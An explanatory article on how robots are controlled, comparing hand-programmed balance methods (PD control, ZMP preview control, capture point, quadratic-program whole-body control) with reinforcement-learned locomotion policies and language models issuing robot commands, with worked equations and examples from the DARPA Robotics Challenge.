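# Large language models and the control of robot movement, compared with scripted and learned controllers

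## What controlling a body requires

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained mainly to predict text. Current models also accept images and write computer programs, and engineers have begun to connect them to robots. To control a robot's body, an LLM would have to keep it upright, make it walk and use its hands on objects and tools. Much of this work has little to do with language. Motors need new commands hundreds of times a second, and a two-legged robot starts to fall as soon as its weight drifts away from its point of support.

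### Joints and the control loop

A robot's body consists of rigid links, the joints that connect them, and motors that drive the joints by applying torque, a turning force. The textbook *Modern Robotics* (Lynch and Park, 2016) defines a robot's degrees of freedom as the smallest number of coordinates needed to specify where every part of it is. A door has one, the angle at its hinge. A rigid object floating in space has six, three for its position and three for its orientation. The Unitree G1, a light humanoid robot, has 29 motorised joints: seven in each arm, six in each leg and three at the waist. The position and orientation of its body add six more degrees of freedom, which no motor acts on directly. The robot can only move through a room by pushing against something, usually the floor.

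Control is a loop in which sensors measure the state of the body, a computer calculates a command, the motors execute it, and the sensors measure again. The rule that turns measurements into commands is called a policy, whether a programmer wrote it or training produced it. Many of the measurements describe the robot's own posture and motion, and engineers call these proprioception, a term borrowed from biology. In *SENTINEL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the policy for the G1 receives the trunk's linear and angular velocity, the direction of gravity, the angle and speed of all 29 joints, and the previous command. These total 96 numbers at every step, not counting any camera image.

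Many humanoid policies output target angles for the joints and leave the torques to a simpler mechanism, the proportional-derivative (PD) controller. Wang and colleagues give its formula as

τ = Kp(q_target − q) − Kd·q̇

where τ is the torque, q the measured joint angle, q̇ the speed of the joint, and Kp and Kd fixed positive numbers that engineers call gains. The first term behaves like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, harder the further away it is. The second behaves like a damper and resists fast movement, so that the joint settles instead of swinging back and forth. In code the whole thing is a few lines: read the angle, subtract the last reading to estimate the speed, compute τ, send it to the motor, repeat.

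The spring produces no torque at zero error, so a joint that holds up a weight comes to rest off its target. In one of Lynch and Park's examples, the controller has to hold a one-kilogram link level, with the link's centre of mass 10 cm from the joint. With their gains, the link comes to rest about 23 degrees too low. A higher Kp reduces the sag, but if Kp is very high, the joint moves a long way within a single cycle. The torque late in that cycle is then based on an out-of-date measurement, which can cause instability even at this lowest level of control.

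Somebody who wants a cup moved thinks about the hand and not about seven joint angles. Inverse kinematics is the calculation that leads from an end-effector target, a wanted position and orientation of the hand or gripper, to joint angles that achieve it. *Inverse Kinematics*, an online textbook chapter, works through the simplest case, a flat arm with two links of lengths L1 and L2 and a target at distance d from the shoulder. The elbow angle q2, measured from the straight arm, must satisfy

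cos q2 = (d² − L1² − L2²) / (2·L1·L2)

If an arm has two 30 cm links and must reach a point 30 cm from its base, the cosine of the elbow angle is −0.5, so the elbow can bend by 120 degrees to either side. At 60 cm the arm is straight and there is only one solution; beyond that there is none. An arm with seven joints has one more than the six numbers needed to specify a hand pose, so a reachable pose usually has infinitely many solutions, and the software needs another criterion to choose one. Solving for the joint angles does not show whether the forearm will knock a bottle off the table on the way.

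### Why control comes in layers

A walking robot takes many seconds to fetch a cup, but it needs to adjust the torque at its ankles every few milliseconds. Designers therefore stack several control loops, each running faster than the one above it. Loop speed is usually measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second.

| Layer | What it settles | Typical rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Which object to fetch, and in what order to act | One decision every few seconds |
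| Motion plan | The path of the hand or trunk, the next footsteps | A few hertz |
| Balance and coordination | Target angles for all the joints | About 50 Hz |
| Joint control | The torque at each motor | Hundreds of hertz, up to 1,000 |

Published humanoids mostly fit this pattern. Wang and colleagues run their policy at 50 Hz above a PD controller at 200 Hz. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) and *RAPID* (2026) also use a 50 Hz controller, with the layer below it running at 500 Hz and 1,000 Hz respectively. But some systems divide the layers differently. *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (2025) puts a 20 Hz command module above a 100 Hz balance controller, and Figure, a company that builds humanoids, reports joint targets at 200 Hz and balance at 1,000 Hz in *Introducing Helix 02*. A secondary summary, Curiosity's *Figure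 Helix (Figure 02)*, gives 7 to 9 Hz for the language layer of the company's earlier system.

The upper layer sends the lower one a short list of numbers. In *DemoHLM* (2025), these are the desired forward and sideways walking speeds, the turning rate, the height and tilt of the torso, and the angles of the upper-body joints. A whole-body controller, the fast layer that coordinates all the joints, converts these into targets for the entire robot. The upper layer can therefore set a lower torso height without computing how the knees should move.

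Computing time is one reason for the split. *SWAP* (2026) describes a planner that produces motions by diffusion, which refines random noise over many steps and is too slow for the 30 to 50 Hz that a humanoid needs. *SWAP* also gives a second reason, which is that a single policy would have to learn to avoid obstacles and stay upright at once, and these aims compete. Large models that handle images and language are slower still. *LeVERB* (2025) attributes delayed or discontinuous motion to their size, which is a particular problem when the whole body has to balance. Figure's *Helix* describes a trade-off between the generality of these models and the speed of existing motor policies.

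Tedrake (2024) observes in *Underactuated Robotics*, lecture notes for an MIT course, that when a separate layer plans the footsteps, it tends to choose cautious ones because it leaves out the dynamics of the body. Arms and legs are also hard to control separately, because lifting a box changes the robot's balance and taking a step changes what its hands can reach.

### Balance as a falling pendulum

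A foot can push on the floor and cannot pull on it. On flat ground all the pushes together amount to one force acting at one point, the centre of pressure, and that point has to lie within the area that the feet span. Call its position p, and let x be the horizontal position of the robot's centre of mass and h its height. Suppose that the robot keeps its height constant and does not start to rotate. Then the upward part of the ground force equals the weight, mg, and the line of the force has to run from p through the centre of mass, since it would otherwise spin the body. A force with that slope has a horizontal part of mg(x − p)/h. Dividing by the mass m gives

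x'' = (g/h)(x − p)

where x'' is the horizontal acceleration and g is 9.81 m/s². Tedrake reaches the same equation from the full balance of moments. Roboticists call it the linear inverted pendulum model, which *Capture Steps* (2020) credits to Kajita and colleagues, and it resembles a walker on one leg, toppling away from its foot. The acceleration points in the same direction as the offset, so any offset feeds its own growth.

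For a body that starts at rest with an offset x₀ and a fixed p, the solution is

x(t) − p = x₀ cosh(t/T), with T = √(h/g)

The body's mass cancels out. For a centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor, T is about 0.3 seconds. Without correction, an offset of 1 cm grows to 1.5 cm after 0.3 seconds, 2.7 cm after half a second and about 14 cm after one second, when the body is moving at 45 cm per second.

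How late the correction can come depends on the capture point, which the handbook chapter *Modeling and Control of Legged Robots* gives as x + T·x', where x and x' are the position and speed of the centre of mass. While the capture point lies over the supporting foot, the robot can come to a stop by shifting its pressure to that point. Once the capture point is outside the foot, the robot's only remaining option in the simple model is to take a step. In the example, the capture point is 5 cm out after half a second and 27 cm out after a full second. If the sole extends 10 cm in that direction, the controller has roughly 0.7 seconds to correct the motion without a step.

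That much time is available only if nobody has touched the robot. If a shove sets the same robot moving at 0.3 m/s from a perfectly centred stance, its capture point jumps to 9 cm at once, and about 0.03 seconds remain, enough for a single correction at 50 Hz. The longest delay that still allows balancing therefore depends on the disturbance. The model also ignores that a real robot can gain some leeway by swinging its arms or bending at the waist, and loses some because its legs take time to move. With stiff ankles, it can stand still for a while without new commands because the pressure under the sole shifts passively, but only while disturbances are small.

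### Contact, grip and tools

An arm bolted to a table tolerates delays more easily, because its PD controllers hold the last target until a new one arrives. Contact makes hands and tools hard to control, and a faster control loop alone does not help much with that.

A controller first has to account for friction. In the usual model, called Coulomb friction, a surface resists sliding with a sideways force of at most μ times the force pressing on it, where μ depends on the two materials. To hold a 200 g paper cup between two fingertips with μ at 0.5, each finger has to press with about 2 newtons, roughly the weight of the cup. The cup slips if the fingers press less and crumples if they press much harder. A photograph doesn't show μ or how hard the fingers are pressing, and moisture on the cup can change μ.

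Mechanics also prevents a robot from setting both the motion and the force in the same direction, as Lynch and Park point out. If the robot imposes the motion, the environment determines the force. Writing on a blackboard therefore requires motion control along the board and force control into it. A controller that works only with positions handles this badly. If its target is a few millimetres behind the board's surface, the spring term pushes with a force that depends on the gains and on how much the chalk gives.

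A robot's cameras also cannot always see what its hands are doing. A hand hides the thing it is gripping, and a peg hides the hole it is going into. Figure put cameras in its robot's palms and sensors in its fingertips that register a force of three grams. The company has demonstrated tasks where these help, such as picking a pill out of an organiser when the head camera's view is blocked, or pressing 5 ml out of a syringe whose plunger resists unevenly. Calculation cannot fully replace such sensing, because the standard equations of motion omit friction and the play in gears, as Lynch and Park note. The handbook chapter on legged robots also describes the forces of an impact at several points as an open research problem.

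### Where a language model fits in

A language model receives text, and often images, and produces text one short piece at a time. It can't output torque directly, but it can write numbers that ordinary software reads and passes on as a command. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, built such a connection for a simulated two-armed robot. At each turn the model receives three camera images and the robot's state written as numbers, but no depth or force measurements. It must either give up or issue a move command, which specifies a target position, orientation and gripper state for either hand. Fixed software rejects impossible targets, plans a path through the joint angles and executes it at 25 Hz. It then reports how far the hand ended up from the target, along with new images. *LAP* (2026) instead trains a model to express robot actions in natural language,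 though its tests do not cover fast reactive control or extreme precision. In all such schemes, the latency, which is the delay between an observation and the command that responds to it, includes the time the model takes to write its text.

A model has direct control when it sets every motion target itself, with no learned motor policy between it and the robot. Zhang and colleagues also require that the model has had no further training for the robot or the task. They allow inverse kinematics, because it is a fixed geometric conversion, but withhold ready-made commands for picking up and placing, which would solve part of the task outside the model. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) likewise uses a model's ordinary output to specify continuous robot poses.

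A model can also write the robot's software. The same work contrasts its method with Code as Policies, in which a language model writes a program that calls existing functions for perception and movement, and with ENPIRE, in which a model writes the code that trains a motor policy and diagnoses the failures. The finished program runs at whatever rate the robot's computer allows, so the minutes the model may have spent writing it don't slow control of the ankles.

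In hybrid control, the model supervises a learned motor policy. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, describes several humanoids with a vision-language layer above a learned whole-body controller. It names NaVILA as a forerunner. NaVILA issues commands in language to a walking policy trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a numerical reward. In *LeVERB*, the upper model outputs codes instead of words, and the controller below turns them into movement.

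How much a demonstration shows about a language model's ability to control movement depends on which of these arrangements it uses. If a language model tells a robot's walking policy to go to the kitchen and the robot walks there, the model has shown that it can pick a destination, but the policy learned to balance in its own training. Under direct control, the model determines more of the movement, although PD controllers and inverse kinematics still handle part of it. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) begin as vision-language models, but further training on robot data changes their weights until they output robot actions. Their skill is therefore no evidence of what a model can learn about movement from text and images alone.

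## How hand-programmed robots move and balance

Hand-written software let robots walk before anyone trained a motor policy on data. Calling all such robots scripted, as people often do, can mislead. Popular Science's *For Autonomous Robots, The School of Hard Knocks Is In Session* likens Honda's humanoid ASIMO to a sophisticated wind-up toy, because roboticists load its behaviours and set it loose. Scientific American's *The Clumsy Quest to Perfect the Walking Robot* reports that ASIMO calculates the force, trajectory and momentum that each step requires. Both descriptions can be true, because a programmer can fix the order of a robot's actions in advance and leave the balancing to a calculation that runs while the robot moves.

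### Replay, state machines and model-based control

In trajectory replay, a technician records a list of joint angles and times, and the joint controllers follow it. Many factory arms work this way. Feedback at the joints corrects some disturbances, so if somebody leans on a welding arm, its PD controllers push it back towards the recorded path. But the program doesn't use the workpiece's position, so if the part has shifted by 2 cm, the arm welds in the wrong place. Replay works less well on legged robots because no motor acts directly on the position and orientation of the body. A biped can reproduce every recorded joint angle exactly and still topple over. *Capture Steps* similarly says that gaits from central pattern generators, which are programs that produce a rhythmic leg motion, add actuation but no control of balance.

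A state machine consists of several programmed behaviours and the tests that decide when to switch between them. To pick up a cup, it might close the gripper, then lift if the fingers meet resistance or open the gripper and try again if they don't. The program responds only to events for which the programmer has written a test. If the cup falls on the way to the shelf and no test covers that, the arm still moves to the shelf and opens its gripper.

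In every cycle, a model-based controller reads the robot's state and uses equations of the body's physics to compute a new command. Programmers don't have to store a response to a shove from the left at a particular speed, because the controller computes it from the equations. Only trajectory replay uses no information about anything beyond the joints.

Real robots mix these methods. *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017), from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), describes the institute's humanoid. IHMC built an editor for scripts of stored poses, which a human operator could trigger one after another. A lower-level whole-body controller worked out how to move without falling.

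### From footsteps to a path for the body

A walking robot first needs somewhere to put its feet. *Optimization-based Locomotion Planning, Estimation, and Control Design for the Atlas Humanoid Robot* (Kuindersma, Deits and colleagues, 2015) describes how a team at MIT solved this for Atlas, a hydraulic humanoid from Boston Dynamics that stood 188 cm tall and weighed 155 kg. The team was competing in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest that a US defence research agency held between 2012 and 2015. A laser scanner measured the terrain, and the software ruled out surfaces that were too steep, using a set limit. A human operator then picked points that looked safe, and an algorithm expanded each one into a large patch free of obstacles. An optimiser assigned every footstep to a patch and kept each step within the leg's reach.

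The body then has to travel over these footsteps without tipping. Engineers plan this with the zero-moment point (ZMP), the point on the floor about which gravity and the body's inertia together have no tendency to tip the robot. On flat ground it coincides with the centre of pressure p, so the pendulum equation of the previous section gives it directly:

p = x − (h/g)·x''

The harder the centre of mass accelerates forwards, the further back the zero moment point (ZMP) moves. If a planned motion would put the ZMP outside the area the feet span, the foot would begin to roll over its edge.

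A planner starts with the footsteps, which determine where p should be, and has to find a motion of the centre of mass that puts it there. This is harder than calculating p from a known motion. The desired p stays under the standing foot and then moves quickly to the other one. A heavy body can't follow that suddenly, so it has to start moving before p does. In 2003, Kajita, Kanehiro and colleagues solved this in *Biped Walking Pattern Generation by using Preview Control of Zero-Moment Point* with a controller that uses future values of the desired p, much as a driver steers by looking at the road ahead.

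Every 5 milliseconds, their controller chooses the jerk u, the rate at which the acceleration of the centre of mass changes. With the weights in their example, it minimises

J = Σ [ Qe·(p − p_ref)² + R·(Δu)² ]

where p_ref is the planned ZMP, Δu is the change in jerk since the last sample, and Qe and R are weights that the engineer picks. Raising Qe keeps the ZMP closer to the plan, and raising R makes the motion smoother. The best choice of u turns out to be a fixed formula:

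u(k) = −Gi·Σe − Gx·X(k) − Σ Gp(j)·p_ref(k + j)

The first term corrects the accumulated ZMP error e. The second responds to X, the present position, speed and acceleration of the centre of mass, and the third adds up the ZMP targets for the coming steps. The engineer calculates the gains G once, before the robot moves. Gains for targets more than two seconds ahead are close to zero, so the controller can ignore those targets. The ZMP followed the plan closely with 1.6 seconds of preview. With 0.8 seconds, it undershot and overshot, but the motion remained stable.

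The calculation treats the robot as a single point mass. Kajita and colleagues measured the resulting error by applying the planned motion to a detailed model of HRP-2, a 58 kg humanoid. The ZMP strayed from its target by up to 2.3 cm forwards and 1.6 cm sideways. A second round of preview control, using the predicted errors, reduced this to 1.2 and 0.4 cm. The simulated robot then climbed a spiral staircase, but the team had not yet tried the method on a real robot. According to *Capture Steps*, ZMP preview control lets high-quality physical robots walk on flat ground as long as disturbances are small, but the joints must track the planned motion precisely.

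Preview control also cannot enforce a limit, because its formula may accept even a heavily weighted error in exchange for smoother motion. Model predictive control (MPC) instead solves a new optimisation problem at every update. It predicts the motion over a short horizon and finds the best sequence of commands that respects the limits. It executes only the first command, then plans again from a new measurement, so a shove changes the next plan. The two methods are closely related. *A Control Architecture with Online Predictive Planning for Position and Torque Controlled Walking of Humanoid Robots* (2018) derives its MPC from Kajita's scheme, including the assumption that the centre of mass stays at a constant height, which greatly reduces the computation. *An Efficiently Solvable Quadratic Program for Stabilizing Dynamic Locomotion* (2013) explains that MPC had succeeded on humanoids only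 with much simplified models or relaxed constraints, because a full model took too long to solve.

### Solving for the whole body

A path for the centre of mass doesn't determine what 28 motors should do. Kuindersma and colleagues calculate that with a quadratic program, an optimisation problem whose cost contains squares and whose constraints are linear. Fast solvers exist for this type of problem. At each control step, the solver chooses the accelerations v̇ of the body and joints, the contact forces λ under the feet and a small slack ε to minimise

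ℓ + Σ wᵢ·‖aᵢ − aᵢ,ref‖² + w_ε·‖ε‖²

Here ℓ is a penalty for departing from the planned motion of the centre of mass. It comes from a separate calculation on the pendulum model and accounts for the later consequences of accelerating now, which a program that solves one instant at a time would otherwise miss. The sum covers parts such as the pelvis and the swinging foot. For each part, aᵢ is its acceleration and aᵢ,ref the wanted one, which the controller gets from the same spring-and-damper rule that a PD controller uses at a joint. The weights w settle which goal gives way when two of them conflict. The solution also has to satisfy four constraints:

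- **Physics:** H_f·v̇ + C_f = J_fᵀ·λ. The matrix H_f contains the masses, C_f the effects of gravity and speed, and J_f the places where the contact forces act. The equation covers the six degrees of freedom that have no motor, so only the ground can accelerate them.
- **No slip:** the acceleration of each contact point must cancel any sliding, to within ε, and ε has a fixed maximum.
- **Friction:** each contact force pushes on the robot, and its sideways part stays below μ times its pressing part. In three dimensions the permitted forces form a cone, and the program uses a four-sided pyramid instead to keep the constraint linear.
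- **Motor limits:** the joint torques that follow from v̇ and λ lie between τ_min and τ_max.

For Atlas standing on both feet, this problem has 90 unknowns, 30 equations and 112 inequalities. The solver takes about 0.2 milliseconds during typical walking. It starts with the limits that were binding in the previous solution, and these are nearly always still the binding ones. The whole controller ran at about 800 Hz.

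IHMC ran a similar program on its own Atlas. In *Walking on Partial Footholds Including Line Contacts with the Humanoid Robot Atlas* (2016), the robot balances on footholds smaller than its sole by swinging its upper body and stepping quickly. The program recalculates its limits on joint acceleration in every cycle so that no joint hits its stop. In *Predictive Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robot Locomotion* (2020), Atlas climbs a 31 cm step with this type of controller. The approach also works for four-legged robots, as in *Passive Whole-body Control for Quadruped Robots* (2018), where the controller has the same kinds of friction and torque limits and lets a swinging leg miss its target briefly when the leg reaches the end of its range.

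### Where to step after a push

After a hard shove, the planned footsteps may be useless, and the controller has to quickly choose a new place to step. *Capture Point* (Pratt, Carff and colleagues, 2006) proposed a rule for this choice. Once the capture point is outside the supporting foot, the next foot has to cover it for the robot to stop in one step. If the leg can't reach that far, the robot needs at least two steps or falls.

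The robot in the previous section has its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor and a sole that extends 10 cm in front of the ankle. A push from behind sets the centre of mass, which was directly above the ankle, moving forwards at 0.8 m/s. The capture point is ahead of the centre of mass by the speed times T, which is 0.303 seconds for this robot. This puts the capture point 24 cm in front of the ankle, beyond the end of the sole, so the robot has to step.

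The foot needs time to get there, and the capture point keeps moving meanwhile. *Push Recovery of a Humanoid Robot Based on Model Predictive Control* (2016) gives the equation for its motion. As long as the body doesn't rotate and nothing else pushes it, the capture point ξ runs away from the centre of pressure p exponentially:

ξ(t) = p + (ξ₀ − p)·e^(t/T)

If the step takes 0.3 seconds and the robot immediately shifts its pressure to its toes, so that p is 10 cm, the foot has to land at 10 + 14.2 × 2.69, or about 48 cm in front of the standing ankle. By the time the foot lands, the centre of mass is 23 cm ahead of the ankle and moving at 0.84 m/s. Multiplying that speed by T puts the capture point another 25 cm ahead, which is the same place.

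If the pressure had stayed under the ankle, the foot would have had to land 65 cm away, a very long step for a robot of this size. A 50-millisecond delay before the leg starts to swing would move the landing point from 48 to 55 cm.

The foot doesn't have to land exactly on the capture point, because any part of the sole can cover it. Pratt and colleagues also added a flywheel to the pendulum, to represent a person's windmilling arms or bending trunk, and found that the single capture point widens into a region. They tested this in simulation. A real robot's legs may be too slow. Jerry Pratt, who led IHMC's team, told Scientific American that a person has less than a third of a second to swing a leg into place. His team's Atlas recomputed its balance 1,000 times a second, but its heavy limbs could not correct errors as quickly as human limbs do.

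The same article describes a different kind of hand-designed robot, ATRIAS from Oregon State University. Its engineers modelled it as a mass on a springy leg, so that the leg's mechanics absorb much of a disturbance. Without vision or path planning, it could trip over an unexpected obstacle and keep walking. Hand-programming therefore doesn't require the stiff, bent-kneed gait of many humanoids of that period, which comes from their hardware and the model their engineers chose.

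### What the engineer supplies, and how robots fall

The engineer has to supply numbers for the equations. Kajita and colleagues note that ZMP-based methods rely on the mass, centre of mass and inertia of every link, and they include Honda's early humanoid among these methods' users. The controller also needs the planned time of each contact, a map of the terrain, a friction coefficient and many gains and weights. Kuindersma and colleagues found it extremely helpful to be able to try different combinations of costs and constraints quickly.

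The best record of how this goes wrong is *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why*, in which Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own explanations of the June 2015 finals and added observations from the videos. The Japanese team AIST-NEDO had a 4 cm error in its estimate of the ground level, and its robot fell as it came off the rough terrain. If the ground is 4 cm higher or lower than estimated, the foot lands early or late, and the controller has planned its forces for the wrong moment.

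Slipping is hard to prevent because the friction constraint uses an assumed friction coefficient, μ. If the floor is more slippery than assumed, the solver can compute a sideways force that the floor cannot supply. Atlas's feet had no sensors for horizontal force, and Atkeson and colleagues write that this limited their ability to avoid slips. Kuindersma and colleagues partly addressed the case where the plan called for contact but the foot sensors registered none. Their program then assumed very low friction, so the foot pressed almost straight down until it touched the floor.

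A contact that is missing from the model can be worse than a slippery one. During a rehearsal, the Atlas robot used by Atkeson's team caught its head cage on a door frame while sidestepping, and another time it nearly pushed itself over with a drill. The ordinary capture point leaves out external forces, so it gives no warning of such problems. The team therefore estimated those forces and calculated a corrected capture point. When that point strayed too far, the robot froze until a human operator could intervene. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues (2015) report in *No Falls, No Resets* that the team avoided any failure that would have required people to physically rescue the robot.

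Even an expected contact causes trouble when it begins or ends. The number of unknowns in a quadratic program can change with the number of contacts, which makes the commands jump and can make the robot oscillate. Atkeson and colleagues kept the size of the program constant and faded each contact in or out over a short time.

Software errors caused or contributed to other falls. In its account of the finals, MIT says its Atlas fell out of the car onto the asphalt on the first day because a programming error had left the accelerator pedal controller running when the robot began to climb out. This is a typical fault of a state machine, in which each behaviour may work alone but the switch between them fails. On the second day the robot fell because of a yaw wrap error. A heading angle jumps from 180 to −180 degrees when a robot turns past 180, and software that doesn't account for the jump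 can treat a tiny rotation as a full turn. IHMC's robot fell on the stairs partly because of a bug that extensive testing had missed.

The MIT robot's first fall broke its right arm, but it still walked over the rough terrain and up the stairs with 10 kg swinging limply from the shoulder. Feedback can evidently compensate for a substantial error in the model of the body, at least at low speed. Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that any robot fell because it moved too fast or because of dynamic effects, whereas all of the top six teams had major operator errors. The balance calculations seem to have been among the more dependable parts of these systems, but the test was mild because the robots moved slowly and nobody pushed them.

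### Guarantees and present use

An engineer can read the limits of a hand-written controller in its code. If a joint must not exceed a certain torque, one line sets the limit, and the solver either finds a solution within it or reports that none exists. Some limits are less strict than they look, such as the no-slip condition above, which allows some slack, but the code also specifies how much.

Precision is another strength, as long as the surroundings stay the same. An arm that replays a trajectory goes to the same place every time. But in the DARPA finals, a drill bit slightly longer than the one used in practice caused problems for the winning team, from the Korean institute KAIST. Atkeson and colleagues recall similar trouble in another DARPA project, Learning Locomotion, where behaviours that had worked perfectly in their laboratories failed or became erratic on a supposedly identical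 setup at the agency's test site.

Engineers can also prove guarantees about these controllers. *Approximate Simulation for Template-Based Whole-Body Control* (2020) links the full robot to a simple pendulum model and proves a theorem about how closely the robot tracks it. The quadratic program includes the required motion of the centre of mass as a constraint, so the theorem holds for every solution the program returns, whatever the robot does with its swinging foot. But the program assumes that the contact points stay fixed and that the friction limits are correct. Atkeson and colleagues doubt that formal verification would have helped much in 2015, because the assumptions behind such proofs rarely cover what goes wrong in the real world. The modelling errors they list for their own robots include leaking hydraulic oil, dust, play in the bearings and links that bend.

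The survey *Optimization-Based Control* credits these methods with a central role in many milestone demonstrations of legged robots, and with advances that led to the first practical deployments, such as Boston Dynamics' quadruped Spot. More recently, *Grounding the three-dimensional divergent component of motion* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, develops a three-dimensional quantity related to the capture point for humanoid balance and push recovery. As of 2026, newer systems also use hand-written control, such as the PD controllers beneath learned humanoid policies and the path planner in the language-model experiment of Zhang and colleagues.

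## How robots learn to balance and walk

In reinforcement learning, engineers write a simulator and a scoring rule instead of writing the balance calculation themselves. An algorithm then trains a neural network to earn a high score. The network is a function with thousands of adjustable numbers, called weights, and it serves as the policy, which takes in measurements of the body and outputs joint targets. It learns from simulated movement and sometimes from recordings of people moving, but not from text, and it contains no language model. Language models can help engineers write the scoring rule, but the policy still has to learn by trial and error.

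Training looks for the weights θ that maximise

J(θ) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards, or scores, for successive time steps, and E is the average over many attempts with different terrain and commands. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so early rewards count more than late ones. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) uses a γ of 0.99 for a simulated humanoid. At 50 steps per second, a reward one second away counts for 61% of its value, and one five seconds away for 8%. A fall ends the attempt, and no more rewards follow, so a policy gets more reward if it corrects a bad lean early.

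### Simulation, observations and rewards

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed a training method that later projects still use or compare themselves with. They simulated 4,096 copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, on a single graphics processor. The policy received a vector of observations from each copy 50 times a second, containing the same kinds of posture and motion measurements that the G1 policy described earlier uses, plus the commanded velocity and 108 terrain heights around the body. It returned new target angles, which a PD controller converted into torques. In under 20 minutes of training, the copies gathered the equivalent of 34 days of walking experience.

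The reward for each step is a weighted sum of nine terms, of which these seven matter most for the style of walking:

| What the term measures | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the commanded forward and sideways speed | exp(−‖v* − v‖² / 0.25) | 1 |
| Match with the commanded turning rate | exp(−(ω* − ω)² / 0.25) | 0.5 |
| Bouncing up and down | −(vertical speed)² | 4 |
| Rolling and pitching | −(roll and pitch rates)² | 0.05 |
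| Jumps in the joint targets | −(rate of change of the targets)² | 0.25 |
| Effort | −(joint torques)² | 0.00002 |
| Long steps | time each foot spends in the air, minus 0.5 s | 2 |

The starred symbols are the commanded values. If the command is 1 m/s, the first term yields 0.02 for standing still, 0.37 for moving at 0.5 m/s and 0.96 for moving at 0.9 m/s. Even a clumsy lurch forward therefore scores higher than standing still, so the algorithm has something to improve on. The other two terms penalise abrupt joint motion and collisions of the knees and shanks.

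Apart from the preference for long steps, no reward term specifies a gait. The ANYmal policies still always ended up trotting, often with oddities such as a dragging leg. Rudin and colleagues had to tune the reward weights before using a policy on the real robot. For Cassie, a two-legged robot, they also had to add a reward for standing on one foot.

Humanoids need more guidance, and their reward functions have often had more than 20 terms. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) uses fewer than ten. The robots earn rewards for matching the commanded velocity and for every step without a fall, and lose some for tilting the torso or crossing the feet. An attempt ends when anything other than a foot touches the ground. The commanded velocity is zero in a fifth of cases, because a robot that has only practised walking would march on the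 spot when it should stand.

### The policy update

During training, the policy adds random variation to its joint targets, and the algorithm has to work out which variations helped. For this it trains a second network, the critic, whose output V(s) is a prediction of the discounted reward still to come from state s. After n steps, the algorithm compares what happened with what the critic predicted:

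Â = r₀ + γ·r₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹·rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ·V(sₙ) − V(s₀)

This number is the advantage, Â. It is positive when the robot collects more reward than the critic predicted, for example by recovering from a stumble that usually ends in a fall.

The most common rule for changing the weights is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It maximises

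L(θ) = E[ min( ρ·Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â ) ]

where ρ is the probability of the chosen action under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. Increasing L makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The clip function limits ρ to between 0.8 and 1.2 if ε is 0.2, so the algorithm gains nothing by making a good action more than 20% likelier in one update. Larger changes are risky because the old policy generated all the data, which may not show how a very different policy would behave. On seven simulated robot tasks, where an untrained policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this limit. Without it the average was −0.39, because training went badly wrong on one of the tasks.

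PPO then discards the data, and the robots collect more with the updated policy. Seo and colleagues instead use algorithms that store old data and learn from it repeatedly. On one graphics card, they trained walking policies for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in 15 minutes, much faster than with PPO. Speed matters because the first policy rarely works on the physical robot, so engineers have to see what goes wrong, correct the simulator and train again.

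### From the simulator to the robot

On the real ANYmal, the policy's weights no longer change and its outputs go straight to the motors as joint targets, so any mismatch between the simulator and the robot affects how the robot moves. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) attributes most transfer problems to motor behaviour and communication delays, and adds that errors in modelling ground contact also degrade walking considerably.

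One remedy is to vary the simulated physics, which engineers call domain randomisation. Rudin and colleagues gave each simulated robot a different friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25, added noise to its measurements and pushed it every ten seconds. Seo and colleagues also varied the robots' mass, the gains of the PD controllers and the delay before a command took effect, and in their hardest setting they pushed the robots every one to three seconds. The policy doesn't receive the friction coefficient as an input, so it must learn a way of stepping that works across the whole range, whereas the quadratic programs of the previous section assume one value.

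The simulator also needs a good model of the motors, which variation can't replace. Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong (2026) describe in *Around the World* how they trained MiNI-Q, a 270 g quadruped with the footprint of a smartphone. They mounted one of its legs on a fixture, moved it with known commands, and adjusted the stiffness, damping, friction and inertia in the simulator until the simulated leg moved like the real one. This reduced the typical joint-angle error from about 28 degrees to less than 2. ANYmal's motors contain springs that are hard to describe with equations, so Rudin and colleagues used a separate neural network to predict the torque.

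An untrained robot on a steep staircase falls at once and learns little from it, so Rudin and colleagues raised the difficulty gradually, with what they call a game-inspired curriculum. A simulated robot that walks off the edge of its terrain starts the next attempt on a harder one, and a robot that covers less than half the commanded distance goes back to an easier one. Step heights increase from 5 to 20 cm, and slopes steepen to 25 degrees. After 500 updates, the policy could cross slopes and descend stairs. Climbing stairs took longer, but after 1,000 updates every terrain type had robots on its hardest level.

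The simulator also contains exact information that a real robot can't measure. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) describes the usual way to use it. A teacher policy first trains with access to everything, and then a student policy learns to imitate it using only the robot's own sensors. MiNI-Q's designers chose a simpler variant that gives the extra information only to the critic, which the robot doesn't need after training.

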